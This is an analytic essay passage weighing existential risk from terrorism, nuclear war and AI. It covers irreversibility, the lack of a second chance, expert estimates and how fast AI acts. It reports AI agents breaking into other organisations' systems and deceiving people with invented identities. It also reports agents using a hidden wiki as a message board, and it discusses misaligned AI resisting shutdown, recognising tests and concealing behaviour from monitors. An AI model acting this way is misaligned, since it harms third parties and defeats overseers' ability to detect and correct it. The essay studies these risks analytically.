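Some terrorists have wanted to cause an existential catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, hoped to start an apocalyptic war and tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) conclude in *Existential Terrorism* that the ambition of such groups "has historically vastly outweighed their capability", but they describe three ways terrorists might still cause such a catastrophe.

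The most obvious case is an existential attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman think an engineered disease is the only existing weapon that terrorists could plausibly make and use by themselves in such an attack. Terrorists could not collect enough nuclear weapons, so they would have to provoke states into using theirs, perhaps by faking signs of a missile launch or by staging an attack that looked like a rival's work. Either plan would take extraordinary skill, and the staged attack would also depend on how political leaders reacted.

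An existential spoiler is an act of sabotage against something that protects humanity. If a large asteroid were about to hit the Earth, a single sympathizer inside NASA might wreck the mission to deflect it. Such sabotage takes far less skill than an attack, but it works only if a catastrophe is already on its way and there is no time to repair the damage.

The last pathway is systemic harm, where terrorists make an existential catastrophe more likely without intending to. Governments might ban research they later need against a pandemic, or spend so much on counterterrorism that they neglect other dangers. They might also overreact. In one of Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples, a state uses a superintelligent AI to hunt down a terrorist group and hurriedly removes the AI's safeguards, creating a greater danger than the group itself.

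In work published in August 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman judged existential terrorism extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. That may not stay true for long, since they named AI among the advances that could considerably lower the barriers to it. The contrast between AI and terrorism holds for the attacks governments have faced so far, which killed people without endangering the species. It is weaker for future attacks, because a terrorist with access to a sufficiently capable AI system might gain the means to cause extinction.

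Nuclear war is a harder case. The main danger to people far from the explosions is nuclear winter. *Public health and nuclear winter* describes how burning cities and industrial areas may send smoke into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. The smoke spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight for years, which causes crops to fail by lowering temperatures and reducing rainfall.

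Xia and colleagues calculate that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States (cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). Reisner and colleagues expect the fires from such a war to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects.

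The US Congress authorized a study of nuclear war's environmental effects in 2021 (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). A National Academies committee published its findings in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems and people would respond. Uncertainty at each stage carries over into the next, so it grows from explosion to famine. The committee did not assess radioactive fallout. It wanted researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes" (Exchange Monitor, *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*).

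Even under the higher estimates, about three billion people would survive a nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider such a war unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. Bostrom was less reassured in 2002, and pointed out that survivors living in Stone Age conditions might be no hardier than any other animal species.

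Bostrom's definition covers any danger of extinction that nobody can rule out, so governments had lived with an existential risk from nuclear weapons for decades before anyone worried much about AI. They relied mainly on deterrence, treaties and tight control of the weapons, and did not fight the preventive war that some people urged in the 1940s. The possibility of permanent loss did not by itself justify such a war.

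AI could still differ in how the loss would become permanent. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins set out three routes to an AI catastrophe. People might use AI to fight more destructive wars, or AI might advance dangerous science, such as biology, faster than anyone can govern it. In both cases, the lasting damage would come from older kinds of threat, such as weapons and disease. In the third route, which is the most directly linked to extinction, people lose control of a system that can plan better than they can and is indifferent to whether they survive.

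After a nuclear war, the smoke clears after some years and survivors can start again. An AI system that had taken control and treated people as an obstacle might still be there to stop them. This is the strongest reason to think an AI catastrophe would be more permanent than a nuclear one. The argument depends on a kind of system that nobody has yet seen, and many leading researchers consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

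### Irreversibility as a reason to act early

Even if AI could cause a uniquely permanent loss, that permanence might not change what a government should do. Environmental lawyers have faced this problem for decades, because nobody can bring back an extinct species. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes two principles.

Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face a potential irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. The legal scholar Sunstein compares this to buying a financial option. An investor might pay a small sum for the right to buy a share at $50 in six months, and lose only that sum if she doesn't use it.

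Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst outcomes. Sunstein gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate how important it is to avoid a small chance of an enormous loss. Politicians put off measures that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. And in some cases nobody can assign a probability, which makes ordinary calculation impossible.

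The economic argument for keeping an option open comes from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 considered whether to open a virgin redwood forest to logging. If the authorities preserve the forest, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot undo logging once it has happened. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth some lost profit when they expect to learn more about the costs and benefits. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, sums up the attitude of people who stress irreversibility as "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn".

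Irreversibility alone justifies very little. An afternoon spent playing tennis can't be recovered, and neither can a lost wisdom tooth, but neither loss calls for special precautions. On this reading, irreversibility makes a serious harm more serious but has little force without one. It gives the danger more weight under the usual rules without changing them. Sunstein's 2006 article also applies its principles to terrorism, so they don't give AI special treatment.

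Sunstein describes a second conception of irreversibility that comes closer to a difference in kind. People who mourn a lost species often mean that it was unique and that no money or other good could replace it. Humanity's future is surely irreplaceable in this sense. But Sunstein says this conception implies no particular policy, only a certain way of thinking about the loss. Irreplaceability is also not unique to existential risk, since a person whom the state wrongly imprisons for life is irreplaceable too.

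Sunstein also thinks some supporters of early action neglect the irreversible effects of that action. A country that cuts its use of fossil fuels may build more nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible dangers of their own, and it cannot recover the money it has spent on the change. "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility", he writes.

### A worked example

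A simple calculation shows when it is worth acting before the facts are known. Suppose that a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real and that, if real, it would do 100 units of harm. Ten percent is a plausible figure for AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad.

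A measure that costs 2 would stop the threat completely. The government can take it now, or wait a year and learn for certain whether the threat is real. If it waits, a real threat may strike during the year, with probability *q*.

Acting now costs 2 in every case. Waiting costs nothing if the threat is not real. If it is real, the government either suffers the loss of 100 or, if the threat has not struck by the end of the year, pays 2 for the measure then. The expected cost of waiting is

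0.1 × [100*q* + 2(1 − *q*)] = 0.2 + 9.8*q*.

Acting now is cheaper when this comes to more than 2, which happens when *q* is above 1.8 / 9.8, or about 18 percent.

Now suppose that nobody can undo the measure. Society must go on bearing it even after learning that the threat was false, and its full cost is 20. The expected cost of waiting becomes

0.1 × [100*q* + 20(1 − *q*)] = 2 + 8*q*.

This can never exceed 10, even if a real threat is certain to strike within the year, so waiting always wins.

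| Chance that a real threat strikes during the year (*q*) | Cost of waiting, if the measure costs 2 | Cost of waiting, if the measure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 18% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Judge Hand's test would approve the cheaper measure straight away, because the gravity of the threat discounted by its improbability is 10 and the measure costs only 2. But his formula does not allow for waiting. If *q* is 5 percent, waiting costs about a third as much as acting now. This is one reason why imminence matters: a danger that is unlikely to strike soon leaves time to find out whether it is real. (The arithmetic also treats a wrong done to a person as one more cost, which nobody who believes in firm rights would accept.)

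If Parfit is right, a loss of 100 is too small to represent extinction. If the loss is 10,000 instead, even the measure that costs 20 is worth taking at once when *q* is above 1.8 percent. With a large enough loss, almost any measure would be worth taking at once, provided that its cost stays the same.

That condition often fails. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how a government might respond to a major attack by surveilling everyone, out of genuine concern for security, and how authoritarians might later take over the system and use it to entrench themselves. If nobody could ever remove them, the surveillance would have caused the kind of permanent loss it was meant to prevent.

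Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of this, and that the loss would be as bad as the original threat. Leaving aside the measure's other downsides, acting now is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 9 percent. This threshold is the same whether the loss is 100 or 100 billion, because a larger loss raises the expected loss from both choices in proportion. If the measure's chance of causing the loss is 10 percent, the same as the chance that the threat is real, acting now is never better than waiting. So someone who appeals to the size of the stakes must also ask whether the proposed measure puts the same stakes at risk.

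The same reasoning applies to measures against a single AI system or person. A company that switches off a system and stores a copy can restart it if the alarm proves false. If the company deletes every copy, it may be unable to recreate the system, since training a new one would probably give a somewhat different result. It would also lose the best evidence of whether the system was dangerous. Detaining a human suspect for a week, and compensating them if it was a mistake, is closer to the measure with a loss of 2, while a life sentence or a killing is closer to the one with a loss of 20.

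## Does the lack of a second chance mean we cannot wait for evidence?

Bostrom argues for acting early both because the loss would be so large and because nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. Someone who doubts that extinction is much worse than the death of most people can still accept the second reason, because it concerns how people find out whether a danger is real.

### Why trial and error fails

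People usually make dangerous things safer by learning from failures. Investigators study a plane crash, and manufacturers change the next plane. Bostrom observes that our habits for handling danger formed this way, because survivors of each disaster could make changes. An existential catastrophe would leave no survivors, or none able to recover, so the usual method of "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" cannot work. People have to foresee the danger and act before the first such catastrophe happens.

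Bostrom then extends the argument to the use of force. He imagines that a laboratory has just built a machine that assembles objects atom by atom. Experts can already predict that such machines will be able to make self-copying devices that would destroy the biosphere, and that a defence will be much harder to build. Most countries accept controls, but one refuses, and persuasion fails. Bostrom holds that other states must then be ready to attack that country. He writes that they cannot wait for a demonstration, because it "might itself be the end". He wants people to settle the moral question in advance, since democracies find it hard to act before anyone has seen what is at stake.

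The lack of a second chance is a good argument against waiting for a catastrophe, but not against waiting for other kinds of evidence. Bostrom's example assumes a good deal of that other evidence, since the experts in it already know what the machines can do.

Physicists have faced the same problem. Before the first atomic test, they could not find out by experiment whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, so they relied on calculation and found that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. When people later worried that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, physicists could point out, as Bostrom notes, that cosmic rays collide at far higher energies in nature. But calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

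For AI, both kinds of evidence are weak. There is no natural record of superintelligent machines to examine, and no accepted theory predicts what goals a trained model will have. That leaves tests on existing systems, and the dispute is largely about how much anyone can learn from them about stronger ones.

### The first critical try

The best-known version of Bostrom's argument as applied to AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide the history of AI into the time before any system is able to kill everyone and the time after. Before that point, researchers can test their methods for alignment (making a system's goals match the ones its makers intended) and fix whatever goes wrong, but after it a single failure is final. Yudkowsky had earlier used the term "first critical try"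 for the first attempt where failure kills everyone, which may come after thousands of others.

They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but no test chamber fully reproduces space, and nobody can bring the probe back for repair.

Unlike a probe, however, a misaligned AI might resist repair. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. So when its makers notice a mistake and try to switch the system off, it may work against them. If it is also much better than they are at planning, they may not get another chance to correct it.

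The argument therefore depends on whether success with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and it might not, for several reasons. A weak system cannot take control, so nobody can observe whether it would if it could. An employer learns something from how an employee handles petty cash, but less about what the same person would do alone with ten million dollars. A capable system may also recognize a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done in the staged email scenario. And when a company trains a model against bad behaviour it has detected, the training may remove the behaviour or only teach the model to hide it.

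Tests on weaker systems are still useful, but more as evidence of danger than of safety. There is little reason to trust a method on better models if it fails on today's, while a method that works today may or may not keep working as models improve.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, and they want an international treaty against it that governments would enforce militarily if necessary. This conclusion goes far beyond the argument about learning. Someone could agree that alignment has to work on the first critical try and still think that engineers could manage it, as they have managed many first launches. The case for the treaty also depends on the claim that engineers would almost certainly fail.

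### A danger that is hard to disprove

Anyone who says that a danger cannot await proof has made a claim that others will find hard to refute. Normally, if a predicted disaster keeps failing to happen, people should gradually stop expecting it. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, and *q* the chance that a real danger strikes in any given year. After *n* quiet years, the probability that it is real has fallen to

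*p*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*p*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − *p*].

If *p* starts at 10 percent and *q* is 20 percent, five years without a disaster lower *p* to about 3.5 percent. But if a government takes a measure that completely stops the danger, there will be no disaster whether or not the danger was real. The lack of a disaster is then no evidence either way, and *p* stays at 10 percent no matter how many years pass.

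Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, and very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the money was wasted, but they have some evidence, because a few countries spent much less and also had few failures. Defenders of the effort reply that those countries benefited from repairs to software everyone used. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would leave no country without a ban to use as a comparison.

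The first-critical-try argument makes the problem worse. If AI can't cause the catastrophe until some system is strong enough, then *q* is zero until such a system exists, and the absence of catastrophe before then is no evidence either way. Yudkowsky and Soares need only claim this much, which is consistent. It avoids the mistake General DeWitt made in 1942, when he treated the absence of sabotage as proof that sabotage was coming. But it also removes the most ordinary way of finding out if they are wrong.

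A prediction with a date can still be hard to test. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). If no takeover has happened by September 2027, Amodei can credit the safeguards and a sceptic can say there was never any danger. The agents' abilities are easier to check, because researchers can test them on an isolated network. In general, claims about what a system can do are much easier to test than claims about what it would choose to do.

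### Was this already true of preventive war?

Russell and von Neumann also thought the chance to act would pass before the proof arrived, since the first sure sign of a Soviet bomb would be a Soviet test. If the United States had destroyed the Soviet Union in 1948, nobody would have learned that the two countries could live for forty years with nuclear weapons pointed at each other. Supporters of the war would have said it had saved civilization, and no evidence could have shown otherwise.

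Their "no second chance" referred to preventing the danger, and people could still learn afterwards whether the prediction was right. The opportunity for prevention passed in 1949, and people then saw the prediction fail. The claim about Iraq was even easier to check, because weapons programmes leave traces that inspectors can look for. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will be alive to confirm it, and if their treaty stops the research, inspectors will have no machine to examine.

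The lack of a second chance is a real difference, but it both strengthens and weakens the case for exceptional measures. It is a reason not to demand proof that only a catastrophe could supply. It also means that a government acting on a mistaken fear might never discover its mistake, and would have no obvious moment to stop. By contrast, the British government after 1945 could see that the war was over and give up its detention power.

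### Gradual deployment and warning shots

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of one decisive try. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt inventions. They distinguish what a system can do from the power its users give it. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before a company lets it make important ones. A system that took its instructions to absurd extremes would fail at those early tasks, so nobody would give it more power.

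They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb failures and recover from them. Examples include better defences against cyberattacks, limits on what an AI agent may access, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of accidents. Most of these would be worth having even if their view of AI were wrong. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers because that concentrates power and a single failure can then do more damage.

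Another reply is that there would probably be warning shots, meaning smaller, survivable disasters that show the danger is real before the worst happens. AI systems have mostly improved gradually, and many companies run many copies of them. On this view, the first serious attempt would probably come from a system strong enough to do harm but too weak to win, so people would get a second chance.

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a probation period screens out incompetence better than it screens out deception, since a system that behaved well because it was on probation would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as speculative and as a problem engineers can study like any other. Companies also rely on their own models before society adopts them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a model known only as Model 2, which is more capable than Anthropic's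 Mythos 5 and which the company keeps for internal use. Slow public adoption offers little protection if the strongest systems do their most sensitive work inside the company that makes them.

There might be no warning shots, because a system clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to wait until people could no longer stop it. People may also have very little time between the first system that could do serious damage and the first that could not be stopped. How much time depends on whether the catastrophe would be sudden or gradual.

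The events of summer 2026 were at least a rehearsal for a more serious failure. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Anthropic found similar cases involving its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left the models online.

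Another incident is harder to blame on the setup. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), the agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people.

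None of these was a disaster, so they are warning shots only in a loose sense. They do show that a warning is useful only if somebody notices it. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January that the company found only in August. (It then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.) Somebody also has to report the warning. Moody says OpenAI apparently knew for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and were using it as a message board.

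People then have to agree on what the warning means. Moody also objects to calling the agents "rogue". Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Both readings may be partly right. A model that attacks a real company because it has good reason to think the company is fictional has shown that it can break in and that its makers may not notice, but it has not shown any wish to escape.

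OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), and Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training. This modestly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because evidence well short of a catastrophe changed what the companies did, and no government had to take an exceptional measure.

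### What outside reviewers found in 2026

The best evidence about the risk from current models comes from the companies' own assessments and from the few outsiders who have checked them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July, including Model 2. One part assesses whether a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's control.

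Anthropic argues that its models are probably poor at acting covertly. In tests they did badly at complex reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Anthropic also thinks it would probably have noticed any severe misalignment that showed up across many situations. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in rare circumstances, but it expects its monitoring to catch most attempts before they do great harm. Together, these claims would support a risk rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" to allow for its uncertainty.

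The company lists ways it could be wrong. The models may be better at concealment than they appear, they may recognize tests more often than anyone realizes, and their abilities may change suddenly as the models get larger. Mowshowitz points out that the evidence about concealment comes from tests, and a model good at concealment might hide that ability during them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument on behalf of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. They describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

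Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

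The last doubt matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model passes the company's checks 99 percent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 1 percent. If a dangerous model would pass 90 percent of the time, a pass reduces it only to about 9 percent. The value of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how well the checks work.

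Yudkowsky and Soares could accept nearly everything in the review. They never said that weak systems would kill everyone, and METR's reviewers were reassured mostly by the models' weakness, a reason that will stop applying as the models improve. Although the review is good evidence against treating the systems of July 2026 as an emergency, we can infer little from it about later systems.

METR's other reviews support the same conclusion. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible", but said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is the trial-and-error learning that Bostrom rejects for existential risks. It was reasonable for Opus 4.6 because people would probably have survived a failure, but nobody could rely on it for a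 system whose failure might kill everyone.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" risk from models that automate research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk was low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check that judgment because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

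Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. But the companies already hold much of the missing evidence, so governments could obtain it through ordinary disclosure laws, without waiting for a disaster or suspending anyone's rights.

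### Expert estimates

With so little direct evidence, people fall back on expert judgment. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster, from all causes, below 25 percent. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists debate such risks for months with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events.

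More recently, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He said this after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had warned that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

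| Source | Date of estimate | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2002 | Existential disaster from any cause, no time limit | At least 25% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
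| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI within a century | 5% (median) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Close to certain |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | More than 10% |

These figures answer different questions, so their range doesn't measure disagreement about any one of them. Still, the superforecasters and the specialists answered the same question after months of debate, and their estimates differed by a factor of about eight. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, but both groups underestimated AI progress on a related question that has since been settled. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International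 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That is a reason to trust their forecasts of AI progress less, though someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve can still be right that people will keep control of it.

Under Judge Hand's test, the choice of estimate could decide the case. If a restriction is justified only when the probability of disaster is above 2 percent, it would be justified on the specialists' median estimate but not on the superforecasters'. More evidence may not resolve the disagreement soon. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute paired people worried about AI with sceptics and asked them which events before 2030 would change their minds. Even the most informative events they found, such as an independent evaluator reporting that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, would probably narrow the gap only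 slightly. The question may no longer matter by the time the experts agree, so a government that wants to act before then has to choose which estimate to rely on.

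## Does the speed of AI leave no time for ordinary safeguards?

A government that has chosen an estimate still needs time to act on it. Courts take months to hear a case and legislatures take years to pass a law. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of that process. If AI could cause a catastrophe faster than this, relying on the usual procedures might mean having no protection at all. Whether it could depends on which kind of speed people have in mind:

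- the speed of a single action: how quickly an AI system can complete one harmful step, such as breaking into a network;
- the speed of a takeover: how long a system would need to get from its first hostile step to a position where nobody could stop it;
- the speed of capability growth: how quickly new systems become more capable than the ones before them.

A single action may take minutes, so the defence against it may have to work without waiting for a human to decide. A takeover that lasted days would leave people time to decide, but only if they had already settled who makes the decisions. Growth over months is mainly a problem for legislators, whose rules may be out of date when they take effect. One kind of speed does not imply another. Chess programs have chosen their moves within seconds for decades without becoming harder to switch off.

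### Missile warnings

Governments have faced very short deadlines since the first long-range nuclear missiles. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. Officers must detect the launch, assess it and reach the president, who may then have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire American missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

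In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command in Colorado showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without President Carter. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

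On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had not been certain. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

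Acting on a warning alone is dangerous because, when real threats are rare, almost all warnings can be false. According to a Senate report, American officers conferred about a possible missile threat 147 times in the eighteen months to June 1980, or about 98 times a year. If the chance of a real attack was 1 in 100 per year, only about one such alert in 10,000 would have been real. AI monitors have the same problem on a larger scale. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless transcripts would have produced about 4,800 false positives across the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned.

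The deadline in these cases was partly a choice. A president faces a ten-minute deadline only if the plan is to launch before the warheads land. Missile submarines at sea would survive a first strike, and their crews could retaliate hours or days later, so a government that relies on them can wait to see whether a warning is real. That is a better response to speed than deciding faster. Slovic and Lin (2020) review psychological research suggesting that quick, intuitive reactions, which serve people well in daily life, may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons.

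### Scarry's case for deciding in advance

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry argues that governments often claim an emergency leaves no time for deliberation, and that this claim is frequently spurious. "Thinking and emergency action are deeply compatible", she says in an interview excerpted in The Rumpus' *Emergency Thinking* (2011). In a passage that The Fortnightly Review also reprinted, she explains that people can deliberate beforehand, write the results into protocols and laws, and then act very quickly. For example, doctors worked out the steps of cardiopulmonary resuscitation long ago, so a bystander who has practised them can start within seconds.

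Financial exchanges apply the same idea to machines. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several percent within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then automatically halted trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds, under a rule it had set in advance. Prices stopped falling and soon recovered most of their losses. No official had to judge whether the fall was justified, and nobody gained lasting power from the halt.

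Scarry is mainly concerned with nuclear weapons. According to Literal's *Thinking in an Emergency*, she argues that governments have invoked emergency for sixty years to bypass constitutional rules on torture, surveillance, presidential succession and declaring war. Frykholm (2012), in *Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry*, traces part of the background to her argument to Clinton Rossiter, who predicted in the mid-twentieth century that the "chronic emergency" of the nuclear age would turn presidents and prime ministers into virtual monarchs.

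A legislature cannot debate a war while a missile is in flight. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports Scarry's conclusion that nuclear weapons are therefore "essentially ungovernable" and incompatible with the American constitution. She would give up the weapons to keep the constitution, while many others would let the president decide alone. Someone who accepts her reasoning could argue that an AI system that acts too fast for anyone to govern should not be connected to anything important, which would also reduce the need for an official with unlimited powers to deal with it.

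A good procedure can require authorization to start a dangerous action while leaving people free to stop one. One objection to relying on procedures is that rules written in advance cover only the emergencies people imagined at the time. Petrov's case seems to support this objection, since the machine's warning was clear and his own judgment prevented a possible disaster. But Petrov used his discretion to hold back, whereas Scarry argues against leaders who want discretion to attack, detain or spy without anyone's permission.

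### How fast AI systems acted in 2026

The clearest measurements of the speed of a single action come from cybersecurity. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building the network and had not deliberately left a way in, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but took a median of 42.6 hours.

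Smaller tasks can go much faster. In April, according to Digital Today, the institute reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, had taken 10 minutes 22 seconds to work out how a program functioned. A human expert might have needed 12 hours, about 70 times as long.

The Zero Energy test had important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that a setup error gave them a head start, and that no security team was watching. The last point matters most for the argument from speed. If defenders take *d* hours to notice an attack and *r* hours to respond, they can stop one that takes *h* hours whenever

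*d* + *r* < *h*.

In the fastest run, *h* was 5.3. A team would have been in time if it noticed after one hour and took two more to disconnect the network, but too late if it waited until the next morning to read its logs.

In the real incidents of 2026, such as the one Anthropic overlooked for months, the delay came mostly from the time taken to notice the problem. Once a company noticed, it could respond quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how, on 20 July, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It needed no emergency powers to do so. Better monitoring would therefore have helped more than wider authority.

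Nobody has measured the speed of a takeover. The nearest evidence is about how fast large teams of agents can work. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work full time in roughly 440 years. But a computer could check the agents' proof, and nobody was trying to stop them. A takeover would meet resistance, and it would probably depend at some point on power stations, factories and other things that agents cannot speed up so easily.

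A hostile system might also prepare in secret for months and move quickly only at the last step. Faster decisions at that point would be of little use. The time to stop the system would be during those months, when investigators could still look for evidence in the ordinary way.

### Is AI progress itself getting faster?

The evidence on capability growth is mixed, and most of it comes from the companies. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and a colleague analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022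 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

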